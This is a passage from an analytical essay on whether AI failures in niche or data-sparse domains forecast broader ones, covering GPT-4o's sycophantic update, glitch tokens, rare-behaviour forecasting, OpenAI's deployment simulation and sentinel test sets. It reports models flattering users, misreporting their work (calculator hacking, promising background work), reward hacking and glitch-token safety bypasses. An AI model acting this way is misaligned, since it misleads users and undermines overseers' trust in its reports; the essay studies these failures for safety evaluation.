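On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes may have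 weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings, flattery earns more when

0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w > 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

Flattery becomes the better strategy once w, the weight of user ratings, exceeds about 29%. If two changes each add 15 percentage points to that weight, neither is enough alone but both together are, so testing each change separately could give reassuring results.

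Whether the early tests and the 2025 update involved the same cause depends on which test is meant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training and found two behaviours with different origins. Deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", was present in every model before post-training. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every post-trained model.

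The 2022 tests gave the user's opinion along with the question, which makes them closer to the behaviour that comes from pretraining. The 2023 finding about people's preferences was a closer forerunner of the GPT-4o failure, since post-training caused that failure. The match is still loose, because Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and the GPT-4o update affected open conversation.

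They also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. They measure how firmly a model holds its answer by the gap between the log-probabilities of that answer and of the one the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces this gap:

push = gap before the claim − gap after it

The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, so the gap is ln(60 ÷ 20), or 1.1. A second model gives them 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. A push of 1.5 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, even though the claim moved both equally. If a model changes fewer answers after post-training, a developer might conclude that it has become harder to influence when it has only become more confident.

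Sycophancy did not keep increasing with model size. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models were less sycophantic under repeated pressure. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, changed its position in debates only 0.01 times on average. Anyone who had extended the 2022–2023 trend to newer models would have rightly worried about sycophancy but wrongly expected it to be worst in the largest models.

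Sycophancy also probably didn't start in a niche. Yao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chat models abandoned between 10% and 80% of their correct answers when a user questioned them. Sycophancy affected ordinary English chat well before the GPT-4o update made it much worse. The early research was niche mainly because few people were paying attention to it.

However, OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although it had research projects on related problems. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. This resembles a case in which growing use of a domain exposes more people to an old fault, but OpenAI attributes the sudden change to the update itself.

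OpenAI's most specific warning came shortly before launch, when some testers who had talked to the new model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The testers had noticed the fault in ordinary conversation, where it later caused trouble. After OpenAI withdrew the model, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw sycophancy as a concern for the whole industry, with no easy fix.

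### Glitch tokens

Of the four niches, only glitch tokens were clearly data-sparse. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary from a smaller collection of text than the model's training data. If a string is common in that collection but almost absent from the training data, it becomes a token the model has rarely seen.

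In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, published in February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to repeat such tokens. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". A version of GPT-3 answered other tokens with evasions, insults and remarks such as "You are a banana." Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused problems, about 133 of which they called "truly weird".

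Many of the strings looked like Reddit usernames, labels from online shops or records from computer games. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer had included such material, while the more carefully selected training text had not.

Later evidence supports this explanation. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for tokens that a model almost never produces even when the prompt strongly calls for them. They used the model's weights to pick out the most suspicious 2% or so of its vocabulary, then tested those tokens.

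| Model | Match between tokenizer and training data | Failing tokens among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Tokenizer made for GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Tokenizer built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Tokenizer made for GPT-NeoX | 175 of 993 |

OLMo had many more failures than GPT-NeoX, but the two models use nearly the same tokenizer, so the tokens themselves cannot explain the difference. OLMo was trained on different data, in which some tokens hardly occurred.

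For OLMo, Land and Bartolo could also check the entire vocabulary. Of its 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and the 993 most suspicious included 175 of them. The warning from the weights therefore had a hit rate of 92% and a lift of about 46:

(175 ÷ 993) ÷ (191 ÷ 49,575) ≈ 46

A token's score, computed from the model's weights, closely tracked how often the token had appeared in training. A shortage of data can therefore be an excellent guide to where a model will fail. But the failures it identified were on the rare tokens themselves and were already present, so this success does not extend to predicting later failures on ordinary text.

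OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, days after the discovery of glitch tokens became public, but the same kind of failure also occurred in GPT-4. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison shows GPT-4 reading that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li et al. (2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from seven language models and three commercial ones.

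Models released since then have the fault too. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models and found that, for 12–20% of the tokens in its vocabulary, each model failed at least one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. That is far above the 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo typically found, but the two studies use different definitions. About a fifth of the failures in *GlitchPatch* involved only counting, which a model can get wrong for reasons other than rare data.

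The repair in *GlitchPatch* suggests that most of the damage from faulty tokens is local. *GlitchPatch* left the model unchanged and replaced each faulty token with shorter, familiar tokens that spell the same string, which fixed 85.1% of the faulty tokens. For example, one model misidentified "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly identified "fort awesome", with a space, as a library of icons. The information was in the model, but the rare token did not retrieve it. Replacing faulty tokens also changed accuracy on questions about neighbouring words by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the faulty tokens had done little to impair answers about those words.

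Glitch tokens can weaken safety training when they appear in a harmful request. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, found that attackers could use them to get past the safety mechanisms of many models, including commercial ones. In *GlitchPatch*, harmful requests containing glitch tokens got unsafe answers 23.4% of the time before the repair and 6.1% after it. But the effect depends on the rare token being in the prompt, and none of this work shows the same fault later appearing in requests without one.

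Later models had glitch tokens too. They inherited the mismatch between tokenizer and training data, so a developer in 2023 could reasonably have predicted that they would fail on rare strings of their own. The insults that made GPT-3 look hostile were mostly a capability failure, because the model could not read the token, so there was little reason to expect hostility toward users who typed ordinary words.

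### Why three out of four is not a rate

On a generous count, three of the four niche failures came before broader ones. But the fourth, which stayed local, was the only one in a clearly data-sparse niche, so the other three give little support to the idea that sparse domains in particular give early warning.

Three out of four should not be read as an estimate of how often niche failures spread. Even if the four cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%, and they are far from random. For example, people remember the boat partly because reward hacking became a serious problem in later systems. If coding models had never learned to cheat, the boat might be little more than a curiosity.

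The table gives two invented histories in which people remember failures that spread more often than failures that faded.

| | Spreading is rare | Spreading is fairly common |
|---|---|---|
| Niche failures | 500 | 500 |
| Failures that later spread | 10 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
| Remembered failures that spread | 6 | 60 |
| Remembered failures that faded | 2 | 20 |
| Share of remembered failures that spread | 75% | 75% |

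Someone who knew only the remembered cases would calculate a 75% rate in both histories, although niche failures spread ten times as often in the second. To find the true rate, they would also need to know how many failures people had forgotten.

In November 2025, OpenAI's staff checked several verbal tics. The company's account of the goblin investigation follows the mentions of creatures, which later became more frequent, but does not include how many other tics were checked or how many of those disappeared. Public catalogues of failures are also incomplete. The AI Incident Database has an entry for CoastRunners, but a collection of reported incidents cannot show how many small failures went unreported. Translation-only jailbreaks are an example of a failure that has faded, since they now rarely work on the commercial models that researchers have tested.

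Some failures that stayed local are still famous, usually because they are strange. People remember an insult from GPT-3 more easily than a wrong answer about an icon library, even if both come from rare tokens. A list of remembered failures therefore over-represents vivid failures as well as those that foreshadowed general ones.

Hindsight also makes it easier to match an early failure to a later one. The boat could count as a forerunner of cheating on coding tests, or equally of GPT-4o's flattery, because both came from a reward that did not measure what developers wanted. That description is so broad that almost any later failure of reinforcement learning would confirm the warning. Even when two failures go by the same name, that is weak evidence that they have the same cause. When Jagadeesh and colleagues gave OpenAI's models two tests of reward hacking, the results were not strongly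 correlated.

### What a fair tally would need

A fair tally would start from a list of niche failures compiled before anyone knew which ones would appear elsewhere. A developer could take every misbehaviour that testers logged in one month, including the dull ones, or a random sample if there were too many. For each entry, reviewers would write down what would count as the same failure elsewhere and set a deadline for it to appear, perhaps 12 months. They would also record how much training data the niche had, because otherwise a small but heavily trained feature such as Nerdy would count as evidence about data-sparse domains.

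The tally would also need to include general failures that had no niche forerunner, because researchers could not calculate a hit rate without them. They could find these cases by listing the general failures from the following year and searching the old logs for each one, using the same rules. To calculate lift, they would also need possible failures that testers looked for in the niche but did not find.

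A failure may become widely known long after it first appears. Sycophancy, for example, was common in chat models well before the update that made it notorious. Researchers would need to date each failure by testing old versions of the model. Reviewers who did not know the dates could then judge whether the niche failure and the general one had the same cause.

Such a study would have to be large. In the worked example with 1,000 possible failures, 10% of those seen in the sparse domain later appeared elsewhere, compared with 5% of the rest. Researchers would need about 430 independent failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Many failures would not be independent, since one faulty reward can produce several related verbal tics.

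If a developer finds the cause of a niche failure and removes it everywhere, the general failure never occurs. A simple count would score that as a false alarm, even though the warning led to the repair. The tally would therefore have to record what developers did after each warning, and separate the failures they repaired at the source from those they patched only in the niche or left alone.

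## Do failures on rare or difficult inputs forecast behaviour in ordinary use?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a method for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release, and compared its forecasts with measured results. Such forecasting is easier than following hundreds of niche failures for a year. Anthropic extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small test, while OpenAI replays ordinary conversations with the new model. Their results help show when behaviour on a small or unusual set of inputs predicts behaviour in ordinary use, although neither company set out to study data-sparse domains.

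### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send billions. If one query in 100,000 gets dangerous instructions out of the model, the test has about a 1% chance of including such a query.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close a model comes to failing on each query. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each query has an elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the bad behaviour. Researchers can estimate p by asking the same query many times and counting the bad answers. It takes less compute to write one bad answer in advance and calculate the probability that the model produces exactly that text, but this misses bad answers with different wording.

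They turn each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest-scoring queries, the relation between a score and its rarity is often close to a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ a × ψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n queries, about one query should reach the score that a share of 1/n exceed. Putting 1/n into the equation and solving for the score gives

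forecast of the highest score in n queries = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous query has a probability of 0.1%. A line through these two points gives a = −8.0 and b = −22.4.

| Number of queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
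| 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.65 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The most dangerous of 100,000 queries should therefore get a bad answer about 2% of the time. A tester who read one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would probably have found no bad answers. Even if each of 100,000 queries has only a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

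To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% were. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% would count as close if the true probability were anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

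They also forecast whether a model would choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when none of the instructions in the test made the model prefer the misaligned answer, and on those questions the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

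### How much one query can tell

Asking a model the same thing thousands of times can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

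Sampling 10,000 answers is expensive, so the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and corrected for the difference:

estimate of p = average of [h(x) × P_original(x) ÷ P_unsafe(x)]

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and the two P terms are the probabilities that each version produces x. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly.

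The estimates also depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. The most dangerous rewording of one request raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. If an English request and its Swahili translation produce harmful answers at different rates, the cause could therefore be the wording rather than the language, so testers need to compare several versions of the request in each language.

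Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to reliably forecast the worst results among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could fall in both groups. The result therefore does not show that the method works on new kinds of request.

### When the test misses a whole kind of input

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries after release. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict the temperature further down. However, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, which shallow readings would not reveal.

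A forecast based on test scores can also miss failures in a domain that is new or too rare to appear in the test. If one query in 10,000 is in Yoruba, a random test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of including none, while a million queries after release will include about 100. If the model is much less safe in Yoruba, the worst failures may come from those 100 queries, and a line fitted to English scores will not predict them.

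Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this problem by telling a model to keep a password secret and giving it prompts that tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They designed this mixture to make the forecast too low. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

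The same thing happened with prompts from real people. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

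Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts were more often too high than too low. The difference may come from their queries. One model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same instruction, so they were probably more alike than prompts from thousands of users.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In the password test, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But when the training had no safeguard against added risk, the forecast became more accurate while the model's highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

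Rare-behaviour forecasting uses common inputs to predict failures on rare ones, which is the reverse of using data-sparse domains to predict failures in ordinary chat. It also works best when the rare inputs are extreme examples of the common ones. Both points limit how far it applies to failures in a data-sparse language such as Swahili.

### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 known types of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or giving help with violence,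 and an automated audit looks for new types. The rate of each type is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations with the model and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 failures in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

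The researchers made the forecasts for earlier models after those models were released. They publicly registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

The researchers compared the simulation with two methods that need fewer resources. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made a model misbehave. The other assumes that each failure will be as common in the new model as in the last one.

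| What the researchers compared | Deployment simulation | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Correct direction, all changes | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Closer estimate of GPT-5.4's rate | 6 of 9 | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer estimate of GPT-5.4's rate | 11 of 20 | Last model's rates: 9 of 20 |

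OpenAI emphasises the top row, where the simulation was right on 92% of the 13 changes and the difficult prompts on 54%. Only four of these changes come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because the prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models and so gave no direction. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven.

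Deployment simulation did not clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 types of failure, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference well within chance. Where the rate had changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. A developer cannot use that result to choose a method, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. Selecting those cases also favours the simulation, since assuming no change is bound to be inaccurate for the rates that changed most.

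A Swahili test meant to forecast English failures would also need to be compared with a forecast based on last month's English rates. Even replaying about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 did not clearly predict GPT-5.4's failure rates better than the previous model's rates did.

### Calculator hacking

The simulation may be more valuable for finding failures that nobody was measuring. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, and their automated audit found the behaviour, so the simulation would have given a warning. This is one success, and the failure was fairly common. The audit also found it in a sample of ordinary conversations, without needing a data-sparse domain.

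The simulation predicted that the failure would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been more accurate, too low by a factor of only about 3.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. The simulation still gave the wrong rates for some failures when they ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so changes in users' requests could not explain those errors. Failures that involve tools are especially hard to simulate because web pages and files change. In a later experiment with coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it the original conversation, the relevant code and records of earlier tool use. A model asked to pick the real session then chose the simulated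 one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without this information and close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why difficult prompts were a weaker guide

Difficult prompts produce many more failures than ordinary ones, so they are attractive as an early indicator. GPT-5.1, for example, failed on 29.4% of the Challenging Prompts about harassment but in only 0.07% of real replies. Testers need far fewer prompts to measure the higher rate. Similarly, under the probit relation, small differences between models can become larger in a harder domain.

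But failure rates on difficult prompts and in real use sometimes moved in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on difficult prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation also mispredicted this last change in real use.

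One likely reason is that OpenAI chose prompts that had each made an earlier model misbehave. These prompts are good for checking whether developers have fixed old faults, but they may not reveal a new fault that arises in other conversations.

To turn failures on difficult prompts into a forecast for real use, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each type of failure:

ln(real rate) = α × ln(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

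The estimates of α and β came from only three earlier models, so one unusual model could tilt the line. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which had become too easy to measure the failures that remained. The line predicted a failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000 in ordinary use, while the simulation predicted 12.0. The actual rate was 11.4.

The number of failures in ordinary use also depends on how often people make each type of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on each type by that type's frequency. In its example, a model refuses 90% of requests for sexual content and 90% of requests for violent or extremist content, but one type is expected to produce about ten times as many failures in real use as the other.

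Leaving out the three ties, difficult prompts gave the right direction for 16 of 24 changes. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this suggests only a weak link with ordinary use.

### Difficult is not the same as data-sparse

Difficult inputs do not always come from data-sparse domains. An elaborate attempt to trick a chatbot in English is difficult even though English chat is among the domains that training covers best, while a question in Yoruba about how to cook beans comes from a data-sparse domain but is easy for anyone who speaks the language. OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts because a model had failed on them, not because similar text was scarce in training. Williams and colleagues also report results by type of misbehaviour, not by language, so the 54% figure does not measure how well failures in data-sparse domains predict failures elsewhere.

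Failures on ordinary requests in a data-sparse domain might predict behaviour in ordinary use better than failures on difficult prompts do, because testers could choose the requests at random instead of selecting old failures. They might also predict it less well, since a model can fail in Yoruba simply because it does not understand the question. Researchers could test this by adding failure rates from several data-sparse domains to a forecast based on replayed conversations and checking whether the forecast for English improves.

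OpenAI also gets its warning by testing a model before release, when the model may already have the fault in every domain. The warning is early because the test comes before the release, not because the fault appears in one domain before another.

### What replayed conversations miss

When a kind of task is very new, it is data-sparse for the model and absent from the old conversations that a developer would replay. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods, which the company tried out in 2026, at first with limited internal access. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

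Even familiar uses change over time. When Williams and colleagues replayed public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, their average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts from WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, so public data could give outside researchers a rough forecast. OpenAI now includes such simulations in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For GPT-5.5, it replayed recent conversations with GPT-5.4 and warned that the estimates were imperfect, partly because what people ask changes over time.

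The main study left out business accounts, use through other companies' software, temporary chats and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out conversations with attached files, and most unusual file formats probably reach ChatGPT as attachments.

Other groups are present but too small to affect the results. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 is in a particular low-resource language. A simulation of 200,000 conversations would contain about 40 of them. If the model's failure rate in that language doubled from 5% to 10%, the expected number of failures would rise from two to four. The failure rate across all conversations would rise by only one per 100,000, which would be easy to miss amid ordinary variation. For comparison, the overall harassment rate rose by about seven per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

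OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the imbalance. A sentinel test set, a fixed set of prompts from data-sparse domains that a developer runs on every new version, would likewise deliberately include enough rare inputs.

OpenAI also searches for unknown failures after release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models read conversations in several languages, find users who were becoming upset or discouraged, and judge whether ChatGPT had caused the change. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to finish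 work in the background, which it could not do. In another, it misread an ambiguous request, did not ask what the user meant, and wrote a spreadsheet command that deleted all of the user's data.

The search can find failures that no one thought to test for, including in small languages if the judging model reads them well. But it finds a failure only after someone has run into it. It is also likely to miss many of the failures researchers have measured in low-resource languages, because a person who asks for help with a crime and gets it has little reason to be upset.

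## How could monitoring use data-sparse domains?

Developers can run a sentinel test set on every new version of a model to find failures in data-sparse domains before users do. This would be useful even if those failures didn't predict failures elsewhere, because people who speak Yoruba or work with unusual file formats also need a safe model. It is unproven that failures on the test set predict later failures in English chat, so developers should design the set to let them check.

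### Choosing the domains

The developer first estimates how well training covers each candidate domain. For languages, the usual proxy is each language's share of Common Crawl, which publishes language statistics for its crawls. Outsiders have little other evidence. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the mix of languages as multilingual with strong English coverage but gives no shares.

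A developer can count its own data, and should count pretraining and safety training separately:

relative safety coverage = share of safety examples ÷ share of pretraining data

Suppose Polish makes up 2% of a model's pretraining data but 0.05% of its safety examples. Its relative coverage, the second share divided by the first, is 0.025. If English makes up 45% of pretraining data and 90% of safety examples, its relative coverage is 2, which is 80 times as high. Low relative coverage suggests that the model's ability in a domain has grown beyond what its safety training covers. But the domain also needs enough pretraining data for the model to understand it, or most of the failures will come from a lack of ability rather than from misalignment.

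To estimate how sparse the data is for a task, a developer can use the task's share of recent traffic or its share of safety examples. Traffic is the weaker measure because it shows how often people do the task, not how much the model trained on it. For example, ChatGPT's Nerdy personality had little traffic but plenty of training.

The domains should also be unrelated. D'Amour and colleagues found that tests of the same weakness tend to give similar results, so ten closely related languages may provide little more information than one. If a model gets worse in Swahili, Burmese and an old spreadsheet format at the same time, a gap in one domain's training data is unlikely to be the cause.

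### Writing the prompts

Each prompt in a data-sparse domain needs a matching prompt in a data-dense one. For a Burmese request to summarize a file the user forgot to attach, the match is the same request in English. Some pairs should tempt the model to misbehave, and others should be harmless.

Good twins are hard to write. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government bodies, including several AI safety institutes, translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem was already out of copyright in Canada.

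Older test sets have faults too. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 translations from the test set that Deng and colleagues published in 2023, and 11% had noticeable problems or worse. An AI model rated 45 of the 315 original requests as harmless or mostly harmless. The test set includes a request for advice on how to stop criminals from using the user's own credit card details. Native speakers could write half of the prompts in the sparse language and translate those into English, so that awkward translations would not all be in the sparse language.

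The developer then checks that the model understood each prompt, for example by asking it in a separate conversation to restate the request in English. In the joint exercise, one model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent. It drifted into English and discussed where a Hollywood actress lived. Reviewers should record such an answer as a capability failure and leave it out of the alignment score.

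Running each prompt several times also matters more in sparse domains. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers varied more from one attempt to the next in low-resource languages. They also simulated models whose safety depended on a single underlying trait. The first component accounted for only 24% of the variation in scores with one answer per prompt, but 73% with ten.

Repeats are no substitute for more prompts, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If n prompts get m answers each, they carry about as much information as this number of independent answers:

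effective answers = n × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ ranges from 0 (answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (answers to the same prompt are identical). If ρ is 0.5, 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 364 independent answers when they come from 200 prompts with ten answers each, and to about 667 when they come from 400 prompts with five each.

### How many prompts does it take?

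To compare two versions of a model, a developer needs roughly this many prompts for each:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The failure rates of the two versions are p₁ and p₂. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of reporting one when nothing has changed (the significance level).

| Failure rate in the old version | Failure rate in the new version | Prompts for each version |
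|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 1% | 3% | 765 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 |

Detecting a threefold rise takes about 130 times as many prompts when the failure rate starts at 0.1% as when it starts at 10%, which is the main practical reason to monitor domains where models fail often. The actual reduction in prompts is smaller, because a change that triples a low failure rate will usually raise a high one by a smaller factor. If the failure rates in the two domains follow a probit line with a slope of 1, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% in the dense domain corresponds to a rise from 10% to about 17% in the sparse one. Detecting the rise in the sparse domain takes about 340 prompts, compared with 7,800 in the dense domain.

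The formula assumes one answer per prompt and different prompts for each version. A sentinel set uses the same prompts every time, which usually reduces the number needed. For example, if the failure rate rises from 10% to 20% and the new version fails on every prompt that the old one failed on, about 76 prompts would be enough to detect the rise, instead of 196.

A set of 200 prompts cannot rule out rare failures. If a model fails on none of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

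Generating the answers is fairly cheap. Five sparse domains with 400 prompts each, plus a twin for every prompt, make 4,000 prompts, or 20,000 answers at five per prompt. A developer could run the full set on every release and a smaller set on checkpoints during training, perhaps using an activation monitor to pick out checkpoints that need the full set. Native speakers' time is likely to cost more than generating the answers.

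### Too many alarms

Suppose a developer tests 50 domains at the 5% level and the model has not changed. On average, 2.5 domains will still show a significant difference, and at least one will do so 92% of the time. About half of these false results will look like improvements. Testing 20 checkpoints this way would produce about 50 false results.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 50 domains each test uses a 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. The number of prompts needed in each domain to tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one rises from 196 to about 430.

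The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the share of alarms that are false, which suits a developer who can afford to investigate a few of them. For each domain, the developer calculates a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and ranks the domains from the smallest p-value to the largest. The domain in position k passes if

p ≤ (k ÷ number of domains) × q

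where q is the share of false alarms that the developer will accept. The developer investigates the lowest-ranked domain that passes and every domain above it. With 50 domains and q at 10%, the limits for the first four positions are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.012, and no later domain passes, the developer investigates three domains. The Bonferroni correction would have flagged only one.

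A simpler method is for the developer to retest every flagged domain with fresh prompts, which reduces the average number of false results from 2.5 to 0.125. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, both tests will detect only 64% of real changes, so the second test should be larger.

Requiring agreement between domains also reduces false results. If five unrelated domains each have a 5% chance of a false result, the chance that two or more give one at the same time is only about 2%. A change that affects several domains is also more likely to have a cause that could affect English.

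### Deciding in advance what an alarm means

An alarm that nobody has planned for is easy to explain away, especially just before a launch. A developer could agree on rules like these beforehand:

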